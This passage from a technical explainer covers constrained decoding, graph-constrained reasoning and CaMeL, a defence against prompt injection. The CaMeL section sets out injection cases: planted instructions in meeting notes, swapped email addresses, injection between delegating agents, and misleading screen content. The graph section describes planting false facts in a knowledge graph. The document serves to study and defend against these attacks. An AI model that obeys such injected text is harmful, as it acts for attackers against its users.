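- **SHIM**, from Özgü and colleagues, learns the correction in advance from 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar, using the parser's position as a clue to whether a valid ending is likely.
- **GrammarRL** trains the model itself to prefer good valid outputs.

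The sampling methods can be slow. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, ASAp took up to 20 times as long as plain masking and, on average, ended up further from the correct distribution. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long and reduced the distortion by a factor of four to five. GrammarRL adds no time when the model runs, and Tuccio and colleagues report that it improved scores by 9.8 points on average over masking and picking the most probable token at each step. But it changes the model's weights, and avoiding that is one of the main attractions of external context.

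### The dispute over reasoning

Requiring a format may also make models reason less well. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that several models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in JSON, although some did better on classification. One cause was the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. With a newer OpenAI feature that enforced a full schema, GPT-4o-mini scored within three points of its free-text results on all three reasoning tasks and did better on one.

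Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean*, a reply from .txt, that the prompts were not comparable. One of the prompts given to Llama 3 8B in the JSON tests included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. When Kurt used the same improved prompt with and without enforcement, the model scored 77% on the last-letter task with enforcement and 73% without. The difference is about six questions out of 150, and .txt has an interest in the result because it develops Outlines, but the criticism of the prompts is sound.

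Later experiments measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models the same prompt with and without a mask. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when asked for the format.

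However, in *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), the same Claude model's score on hard maths problems fell 36.2 points, from 88.7% to 52.5%. Fan's prompt asked for a much more elaborate JSON object, with fields for the known values, the approach and a check of every step, and many replies ran out of space. When Fan asked for the same content in ordinary prose, the model scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the loss.

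Fan's explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and only models with capacity to spare can do both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected on the same problems. But the two models scored almost the same without JSON (89.3% and 88.7%), so Fan could not measure spare capacity beforehand. On a harder competition, even Claude Opus 4.7 got seven fewer problems right out of 133 with JSON.

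Letting the model reason first and format its answer afterwards recovers most of the loss. In Fan's experiment, this raised Haiku's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, compared with 89.0% without any formatting. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) do both in one pass, using a mask that switches on only after the model produces a trigger token. Using separate steps nearly doubles the number of tokens, while the trigger method adds fewer than 15.

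### A proof about masking, and its conditions

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same and the mask allows the correct answer. The proof follows from the masking formula. At each token of the correct answer, masking divides the token's probability by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at that step. For an answer of T tokens,

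$$P_{\text{masked}}(\text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(\text{correct})$$

because no Z is greater than 1. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.54, and Z is 0.9 at one step, 0.8 at another and 1 elsewhere, masking raises the probability to 0.54/0.72 = 0.75.

The proof is compatible with the distortion described earlier. Suppose the B string in that example is correct. Masking raises its probability from 9% to 10%, as the proof requires, but raises the probability of the wrong A string from 0.9% to 90%. Without the mask, most outputs would be invalid, but a program could retry until it got a valid one, which would be correct 91% of the time. The proof compares masking with a single unmasked attempt, but many real systems retry.

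Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. They report gains of up to 17.4 points from validity constraints, their term for knowledge about the answer that is added to the schema. The largest gain was on the last-letter task, where Llama 3 8B's score rose from 53.6% to 71.0%. Every question in that task had four names, so the schema required exactly four letters. In one example, the model had correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya", and the length rule restored the missing letter. Enforcing only the JSON format did not change Llama's score, and it made little difference for most of the other models when they had reasoned freely first.

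Results also depend on which answers count as correct. When Gemma 2 9B had to reason inside the JSON, it scored 86.7% on a set of school maths problems with a mask and 0% without one, because almost none of its unmasked replies parsed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the replies they rejected were still readable, such as correct JSON inside a code fence. If an operator would accept those replies, a schema that forbids them breaks the proof's condition that the mask must allow the correct answer. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, gave credit for answers they found in badly formatted replies, which probably explains some of the small loss they attribute to masking.

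In another test, models classified film reviews while the mask blocked the natural answers, "Positive" and "Negative", and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. Forcing a model to begin its reasoning in a particular way had mixed effects. The opening "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered the same model's score on competition maths by 6.6 points.

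### Small models and the calendar test

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, May 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the proof. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights attempted short puzzles, with either a prompt requesting JSON or an enforced schema that had room only for the answer. The table gives percentages of all replies.

| Measure | JSON requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5 | 100.0 |
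| Correct answer, valid or not | 19.7 | 11.0 |
| Correct and valid | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5 | 88.9 |

Enforcing the schema lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, but nearly all of the lost correct answers were in replies that a program could not have used. The rate of usable correct answers fell by only one point, which is within the margin of error. Enforcement probably also changed the models' reasoning, because it prevented them from writing out their working where the schema had no place for it. On two-step arithmetic, 32.2% of the unmasked answers were correct but only 3.3% were both correct and valid, which suggests that the models often did this when the schema was not enforced.

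The result of Ray's other main test is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid with or without enforcement, but the share that was correct fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was enforced. In 102 of the 104 incorrect entries, the only error was the meeting's length. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became an entry for 180 minutes.

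Masking alone can't have caused this. The proof's algebra applies to a whole output as well as to its final answer, so masking never lowers the probability of any complete output it allows. If the unmasked entries were already valid, the mask had almost nothing to remove. Something else must have differed between the two modes. The prompts may not have matched, or the engine may have imposed a field order or spacing pattern that the validity check ignored. Ray doesn't isolate the cause, but does report that another model's accuracy changed when the same schema ran on different serving software.

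The calendar result is therefore weak evidence against masking in general, but a good reason to test a complete system before relying on it. A developer who tracked only validity would have seen 100% in both modes. Ray recommends counting valid but wrong outputs as well, since these pass every automatic check and go straight to the next program. The effect varied between models. SmolLM2-1.7B, which was poor at producing JSON unaided, became more accurate with enforcement.

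### Valid form and correct content

Chavan tested schemas on five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, using 14 tasks such as extracting the details from a receipt. Without masking, 78.6% to 100% of outputs were valid, depending on the model. With either engine, every output was valid. The content also improved. With XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B's score for correct content rose from 0.77 to 0.99 out of 1.

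The clearest improvement was on the receipt. Two models had written the correct price as text ("4.98" in quotation marks) where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write a number, and they still gave the correct price.

Masking did not help when a model had misunderstood the task. One request required two actions, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B called only the search tool, with or without a mask. The mask allowed this because the schema accepted any list with at least one action. A schema that required two actions would have forced the model to add another, but whoever wrote it would have needed to know what the request required. With XGrammar, Llama 3.2 1B produced both actions and got full marks for including all the required fields, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

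A schema also can't express some rules. Verma points out that JSON Schema can't require one field to agree with another, for example that a stated count match the length of a list. Engines differ in which parts of the JSON Schema standard they support, so a rule that appears in the schema may not be enforced. Developers still need to check the finished output separately.

Even a rule that the engine enforces can leave the right answer unclear. In Verma's tests, a model had to create an identifier for a street address that started with a letter. It wrote "888_7th_avenue", which failed. A mask would have forced the identifier to start with a letter, but nothing in the task determined which of the many valid identifiers the operator wanted.

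Within these limits, the mask works even against a hostile user. If a visitor persuades the library's assistant to book the director's office, the assistant still can't do it, because the software never picks a room outside the list. The visitor might still persuade the assistant to book the meeting room for four hours without a good reason. If the schema had a free-text field for notes, the mask would barely restrict what went into it.

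### Field names as instructions

The wording of a schema also affects the content of an output, because a field's name is already in the model's context when the model fills in that field. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) tested this by changing one field's name from the neutral "steps" to "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps", while keeping the prompt, the structure and the decoding engine the same.

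The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of the seven models on school maths problems. In the last column, the longer name also appeared in the prompt's description of the schema.

| Model | Neutral name | Longer name enforced | Longer name enforced and in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 88.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 68.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 23.73 |

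The new name raised accuracy by almost 8 points for one model and lowered it by 12 for another. For Llama-3.2-3B, the harm disappeared when the prompt contained the same wording, perhaps because the model had then seen the name before writing it. On a harder set of maths problems, most effects were small, but one model's accuracy fell from 41.8% to 24.0%.

Whoever writes the schema therefore shares control over the model with whoever writes the prompt. If an application accepts schemas from outside, for example with third-party tools, its operator should review the text in those schemas as carefully as any other instruction.

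Field names are easy to read, but the same wording helped some models and hurt others, so a developer has to test its effect on each model.

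## Graph-constrained reasoning: keeping reasoning steps inside a knowledge graph

A mask can restrict the content of an output as well as its form. If it allows only facts from a database, the model can't invent facts in the part of the output that the mask covers. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (GCR), by Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), used this idea to keep a model from making up the steps that lead to its answers.

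The database is a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. A small one about a library might contain six facts:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Hill Library | architect | Mary Okafor |
| Hill Library | head librarian | Tom Reed |
| Hill Library | located in | Derby |
| Mary Okafor | born in | Leeds |
| Mary Okafor | lives in | York |
| Tom Reed | born in | Hull |

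The object of one fact can be the subject of another, so facts join into paths. For example, "Hill Library → architect → Mary Okafor → born in → Leeds" is a path of two steps, or hops.

### One question through the graph

Suppose a visitor asks where the architect of the Hill Library was born. Software finds the entity named in the question, Hill Library, and collects every path of up to two hops that starts there. It stores these six paths in a prefix tree, which keeps shared beginnings only once:

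```
Hill Library
├─ architect → Mary Okafor
│   ├─ born in → Leeds
│   └─ lives in → York
├─ head librarian → Tom Reed
│   └─ born in → Hull
└─ located in → Derby
```

(The real tree branches at tokens rather than whole names.)

A first model then writes a path, while the software masks every token that doesn't continue a stored path. After "Hill Library", the model can choose among three relations. If it writes "architect → Mary Okafor → born in", it can continue only with "Leeds", because the tree has no other entry at that point. Without the mask, it might guess "London".

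When the path is complete, the software removes the mask and the model adds a candidate answer in free text. The software uses beam search to extend the most probable paths in parallel, and normally keeps ten. A second, more powerful model reads the question, the paths and the candidates, and writes the final answer. In this example, the candidates might be Leeds, York and Hull, and the second model should choose Leeds because only the Leeds path leads to the architect's birthplace.

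Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the first model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 210,000 examples, each containing a shortest path in the graph between an entity in a question and the known answer. The second model, ChatGPT or GPT-4o-mini, needs no extra training, and the first needs no retraining for a new graph. The method raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 79% to 85% on commonsense questions, using a graph of everyday knowledge, and from 64% to 66% on medical questions, using a medical graph. Each test had only 100 questions.

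### Results on two benchmarks

The main tests used WebQSP and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), two sets of questions about facts in Freebase, a large general knowledge graph. The table gives hit rates and F1 scores as percentages. A hit means that the output contains at least one correct answer, while F1 also penalises wrong and missing answers. RoG, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, retrieves paths and puts them in the prompt without masking anything. GNN-RAG selects facts with a small graph neural network, and the version shown adds RoG's paths.

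| System | WebQSP, hit | WebQSP, F1 | CWQ, hit | CWQ, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no graph | 59.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 | 30.2 |
| RoG | 85.7 | 70.8 | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| GNN-RAG with RoG's paths | 90.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| GCR with ChatGPT | 92.6 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 60.9 |
| GCR with GPT-4o-mini | 92.2 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 61.7 |

GCR had the most hits on both sets, but its best F1 was only 0.6 points above GNN-RAG's on WebQSP and 1.3 points above on CWQ. It took 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 16.1 for Think-on-Graph, an agent that explores the graph through repeated model calls.

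The WebQSP and CWQ benchmarks are unreliable. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) audited samples of both and judged only 52% of the WebQSP answers and 49.33% of the CWQ answers to be correct. A hit therefore shows that a system's answer matched the benchmark's, which may be wrong. GCR's first model also trained on questions from both benchmarks, so it may have learned some of their errors.

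### Removing the constraint

To find out what the mask contributes, Luo and colleagues switched it off and let the same fine-tuned model write paths freely. They measured the hit rate and the share of correct answers whose path exists in the graph, which they call the faithful reasoning ratio. With the mask, the ratio was 100% on both benchmarks, because the mask only allows paths that exist in the graph. Without it, the ratio on CWQ fell to 48.1%, while the hit rate barely changed. On WebQSP, both fell significantly.

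In their survey of systems that combine graphs with language models, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) take the CWQ result as a sign that path conformance and answer accuracy are different properties, which seems right. The WebQSP result shows that the mask can also improve answers, but its reliable benefit is that every step is a fact someone can look up.

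In one of the paper's examples, the question is where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. Without the mask, the model wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer evidently didn't come from the path. With the mask, both the path and the answer gave Mobile. The masked path is a better explanation to show a user, but the model may still have taken the answer from memory. Changing the birthplace in the graph and asking again would test this, but Luo and colleagues don't report such a test.

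The ratio also excludes wrong answers. GCR with GPT-4o-mini gave no correct answer to about a quarter of the CWQ questions, and the paths behind those failures also all existed in the knowledge graph. So a path can exist in the graph and still lead to a wrong answer.

Software could also get real paths without the mask, by letting the model write freely, looking up each step afterwards and discarding any path that contains an invented fact. But on CWQ it would have to discard many paths, including about half of those behind correct answers.

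### Real paths that miss the question

In the library graph, the mask allows both "Hill Library → head librarian → Tom Reed → born in → Hull" and the path to Leeds, because the tree records only how facts connect, not what the visitor asked. A person can easily see that the path to Hull is about the wrong employee, but only by comparing it with the question.

Luo and colleagues report a real case of this. Asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, the system followed a true path about her government position and answered "Queensland" instead of the expected answer, the district of South Brisbane. A path can also lead to the right answer but support it only weakly. For a question about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, the path went from Ferguson to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. She is Ferguson's wife, but having a child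 together doesn't establish that two people are married.

Most of the skill in choosing a relevant path comes from fine-tuning. When Luo and colleagues applied the mask to Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning it and gave its paths to ChatGPT, the hit rate on WebQSP was 28.3%, less than half of ChatGPT's score with no graph. With the fine-tuned version, it was 92.7%. The mask guaranteed that the paths existed in the graph in both cases, so true but irrelevant facts had apparently lowered ChatGPT's score.

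A system can also check the path against the question before answering. In *Deliberation on Priors* (2025), a language model extracts the question's conditions, such as a date or the type of answer required, and judges whether the path meets them. If the path fails, the system tries another. Removing this check lowered the share of questions with a correct top answer from 86.7% to 82.0% on WebQSP and from 75.8% to 70.8% on CWQ. But the check relies on a model's judgement, and the system stops looking for a better path when only one candidate remains.

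GCR's mask constrains only the path. The first model writes its candidate answer freely, and the second model is equally free when it combines the candidates into a final answer. The second model could read ten correct paths and still answer from memory. This freedom is useful because the second model weeds out bad candidates. Without the second model, precision fell from 80.0% to 58.0% on WebQSP and from 61.1% to 32.8% on CWQ. An operator could limit the final answer to entities that appear in the paths, but that would rule out answers such as a count or an explanation, and the model could still choose the wrong entity.

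### Correct answers that bypass the graph

Ordinary accuracy scores give full credit for a correct answer even if the model answered from memory. In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) propose the Knowledge-Grounded Rate, which gives each question 1 point if the answer comes entirely from running a query on the graph, 0.5 if the graph supplies partial results and a model decides the answer, and 0 if the model answers from memory. The rate is the average over all questions.

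They applied it to several systems running on GPT-4.1-mini. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph are agents that explore the graph entity by entity. CCoR, their own system, builds a chain of relations that leads to candidate answers and a second chain to filter them if needed. All figures are percentages.

| System | WebQSP, F1 | WebQSP, grounded | CWQ, F1 | CWQ, grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.7 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
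| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

The model reached an F1 of 47.7% on WebQSP without using the graph. On CWQ, the two agents could search the graph but often used the model's own knowledge instead.

CCoR avoids this by returning a query result as the final answer when its search succeeds, so a model cannot replace it. For example, when asked which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the basketball player Nate Robinson played for, both agents made at least 30 model calls and then answered "University of Washington" from memory. CCoR found eight teams linked to Robinson, filtered them by fight song with a second query, and got the expected answer, Washington Huskies football, in six calls.

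GCR was not in the comparison. It would probably score at most 50% on this measure, because a model always writes its final answer. Its faithful reasoning ratio is 100%, but that ratio measures a different part of the process.

Liu, Zhou and Wang also multiply the grounded rate by F1 to get a combined score, Faithful-F1, but this can hide the problem they want to expose. Suppose a system answers half the questions from the graph and half from memory, and only the answers from memory are right. Its grounded rate and F1 are both 50%, so its Faithful-F1 is 25%. The score would be the same if only the answers from the graph were right. Scoring each question separately before averaging would give 0% in the first case and 50% in the second.

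Replacing the graph's facts is a more direct test. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) put 50 facts in the prompts of six models, without a mask, and then swapped them for facts about a different question. When the prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.231. With the wrong facts, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others, so nearly all of the remaining correct answers came from memory.

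### Missing, outdated and altered facts

If a visitor asks for an opening date that the library graph doesn't contain, the first model must still write one of the six stored paths, because the tree has no entry for "none of these". In a similar example from Luo and colleagues, the system was asked who plays Ken Barlow in the soap opera *Coronation Street* and answered "Ken Barlow", because the graph didn't contain the actor's name.

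Some missing facts do more harm than others. In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed up to 30% of the facts supplied with each of 1,050 questions and tested 13 systems. Removing the facts closest to the answer lowered F1 by 10.3 to 21.3 points. Removing facts around the question's entities, but not directly attached to the answer, lowered F1 by at most 4.2 points and sometimes raised it, perhaps by removing distractions. They didn't test GCR, which might be more sensitive to missing facts around the question's entities because its paths start there. For example, deleting the fact linking the Hill Library to its architect would remove three of the six paths.

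The limit on path length can have the same effect as a missing fact. On CWQ, GCR's F1 was 62.4% for questions that needed two hops and 43.8% for those that needed three or more. But raising the limit to three or four hops made results on WebQSP worse.

An incomplete graph can still be better than none. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) reports that every graph-based method tested lost accuracy when facts were missing from the graph, but that the paper's own method still did better than a model relying on memory alone.

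Outdated facts are harder to notice because the path looks complete. If Tom Reed retires and nobody updates the graph, the mask will block his successor's name in the path even if the model knows it. Once someone notices, the correction is easy because building a tree takes about 0.28 seconds per question. Luo and colleagues also suggest storing trees for common questions, but whoever runs the system would have to rebuild those after each edit. Some questions need old facts as well as new ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues give the example of a facility that changes operator. Answering questions about its current and past operators requires facts with dates.

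An attacker who can edit the graph can exploit the same weakness, because the mask enforces whatever the graph contains, regardless of what a visitor types. If the attacker changes Mary Okafor's birthplace to Hull, the software will block "Leeds" and force the false path, and the faithful reasoning ratio will still be 100%. The second model might reject the claim if it learned the correct fact in training, but it probably won't have learned the facts in a private graph.

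Canedo cites an attack by Zhao and others in which planted facts cut RoG's F1 from 70% to 38%. Nobody appears to have run the same attack on GCR. Canedo recommends guarding write access to the graph as carefully as the prompt, based on his own experiment, which had no attacker.

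## CaMeL: separating an agent's plan from untrusted data

An operator can control who writes to a knowledge graph, but not who writes all the emails, shared files and web pages that an agent reads. Any of these may contain a prompt injection. Training a model to rank instructions by source makes injections succeed less often but doesn't rule them out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, introduces CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), a system that instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what the agent does.

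### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). One model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The other, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text and answers questions about it, but has no tools. The program stores these answers in variables and can use them without showing their contents to the planner.

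CaMeL adds an interpreter, ordinary software that runs the program and makes the tool calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter tags every value with its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). Values computed from other values inherit their tags. In systems of this kind, a value is untrusted if any value used to compute it is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

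Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason.

### One request and its checks

Willison takes an example from the CaMeL paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner might write:

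```
notes = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Bob's email address?", notes)
title = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = find_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose the notes contain an attacker's instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. In an ordinary agent, the model that chooses the next action would read this instruction. In CaMeL, the planner has finished before the program opens the notes, and the program has only one line that sends email. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it can only return text, so the instruction can't change the plan, even without a policy.

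A different edit could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run exactly as the planner wrote it, but send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's developers added tags and policies because the two-model design alone doesn't prevent this.

The operator could choose a strict policy that lets the agent send email without asking only if the address comes from a trusted source, such as the user's request. A looser policy could also allow an email when the recipient already has permission to read everything in it. The table shows what would happen under each policy.

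| What the quarantined model returns | No policy | Strict policy | Policy that also checks readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's address and a document he may read | Send | Ask user | Send |
| Bob's address and a document he may not read | Send | Ask user | Ask user |
| The attacker's address | Send | Ask user | Ask user |
| Bob's address and the wrong document, which he may read | Send | Ask user | Send |

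The strict policy treats Bob's real address and the attacker's alike, because both come from the notes. It doesn't depend on whether the text looks malicious, so an attacker gains nothing by wording it cleverly. But the user has to answer a question even when nobody has tampered with the notes, and must notice if the address is wrong. The policy that checks readers interrupts the user less often, but lets the wrong document through in the last case.

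### What the design guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the protection of the plan control-flow integrity. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can make only the tool calls in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan may contain branches, such as "if the notes say the meeting is cancelled, email the team". False text in the notes can then determine which branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

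An injection can also make an answer wrong, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out about two-model agents in general. The plan then uses the wrong answer. For example, a sentence planted in the user's notes can make a summary of them false without breaking any policy. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful requests from the user, because the planner treats them as trusted and may turn them into harmful plans.

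The guarantee depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the policies are correct. Someone has to write them for the agent's tools and keep them up to date. If a policy treated every file on a shared drive as trusted, the attacker's address would pass the check.

The request must also be trustworthy, and it may not be even when the user is honest. Peters-Gill and colleagues built systems in which one CaMeL agent delegates work to others. The delegating agent could include text from a tool in its message, and the receiving agent's planner would treat the whole message as its user's request. Untrusted text therefore reached a planner even though each agent followed CaMeL's rules.

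The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests of 949 attacked tasks on each of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

Finally, the interpreter has to track data correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in CaMeL's tracking in *The LLMbda Calculus*. When a program skips a step because of a secret value, the skip can reveal something about that value, but the interpreter doesn't tag steps it didn't run. The software around the interpreter can also retry a blocked program without tracking what the block revealed, so repeated attempts could leak a secret piece by piece. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and its developers called formalisation an important next step.

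Garby and colleagues built an alternative interpreter with a computer-checked proof that, roughly, untrusted inputs can't affect trusted results. Untrusted inputs can still affect whether the program finishes, and they can affect trusted results where the program explicitly marks an untrusted value as acceptable. An agent built on this interpreter resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on banking tasks.

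### The cost in completed tasks

Most measurements of CaMeL use AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents on tasks involving untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and a set of attacker goals for each environment, such as sending a phishing link to a colleague.

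Each security case pairs a user task with an attacker goal from the same environment. The first version had 629 cases, and a later one has 949 because it includes eight more attacker goals in the workspace. Program code checks the outcome, so an injection can't fool the judge. The benchmark reports three rates:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
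- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites the latest version of the CaMeL paper, in which CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks and an undefended agent completes 84%. Other results are much less favourable. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) cite CaMeL's published result of 53.6% with GPT-4o, and measured 83.0% for the same model without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reran an adapted version of CaMeL. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but when there was no attack, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks and SecureClaw completed 59.

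The planner's ability probably explains much of this variation, because the planner has to write code for data it can't see. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the exact format of each tool's output to the tool descriptions to get reasonable results. In *CapLite*, Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

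A better planner can't remove this limitation entirely. If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the planner can't write the steps until something has read the email. An ordinary agent would read the list and act on it, which is the behaviour attackers exploit.

Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policies halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies, so their results measure how much protecting the plan alone reduces performance. In the earlier example, CaMeL without policies would send Bob's document to the attacker's address.

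An attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo is only weak evidence of security. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero with a simple filter, a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs, and still completed 74.1% of the tasks with GPT-4o. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' multi-agent version, GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero with no added defence. The stronger argument for CaMeL is that its structure rules out certain attacks however they are worded, which a filter can't do if it is itself a model reading hostile text.

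### Tokens and questions for the user

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL uses 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task.

How many extra questions users must answer with CaMeL depends on what the operator would do without it. Many agents already ask for approval before any action with consequences, such as sending a message or deleting a file. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted how many approvals different agents needed on AgentDojo. They didn't test CaMeL, but they tested FIDES, a similar Microsoft system whose planner chooses one step at a time and can decide to read untrusted text, after which it faces tighter limits on what it may do. They also tested Prudentia, their own extension of FIDES, which tells the planner about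 the policies.

The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini. The middle column is the total number of approvals across the tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Tracks data, asks only when a policy check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

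Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to defences like CaMeL because the defended agent gets no help from a person, while the undefended agent can take every action without asking. Adding such a defence means the agent completes fewer tasks if the operator would otherwise let it act freely. But if the operator would otherwise require approval for every consequential action, the defence lets the agent do more on its own.

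Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. For the emailed to-do list, the user could approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Fewer requests help security as well as convenience, because people who see too many start approving them without reading. CaMeL's developers list this fatigue among the system's limitations.

Even careful policies block some harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that CaMeL and their extension of it blocked the same 17.

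### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

Agents that operate a computer normally look at the screen after every click, which CaMeL doesn't allow its planner to do. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program in advance with branches for expected situations. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks whether the description matches a prediction such as "the login page is open", and the program picks a branch based on the result.

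These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run.

Foerster and colleagues report that their CaMeL agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, when allowed five attempts per task. An undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can grade automatically. The CaMeL version solved 62 of these at least once in five attempts, but only 31 on a single attempt. To get the higher rate in practice, someone would have to recognise which attempt had worked. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

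The system also provides less security than CaMeL with ordinary tools. A policy can restrict `send_email` because the name and arguments show what the call does. The coordinates of a click don't show whether it will, for instance, close a window or confirm a payment, so Foerster and colleagues used no policies. An attacker who controls part of a web page can't add actions to the plan, but can mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen. For example, the agent might click a hostile advertisement when the plan was to close a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the model's answers with the page's underlying code and with a second model's judgement, but their attacks got past both safeguards.

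### Checking the order of steps in advance

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, just before it happens. They can't easily express a rule such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it must later resolve or escalate the ticket", because no single call breaks it. They also can't stop a bad plan until it reaches the forbidden step, by which time the agent may have done a lot of work.

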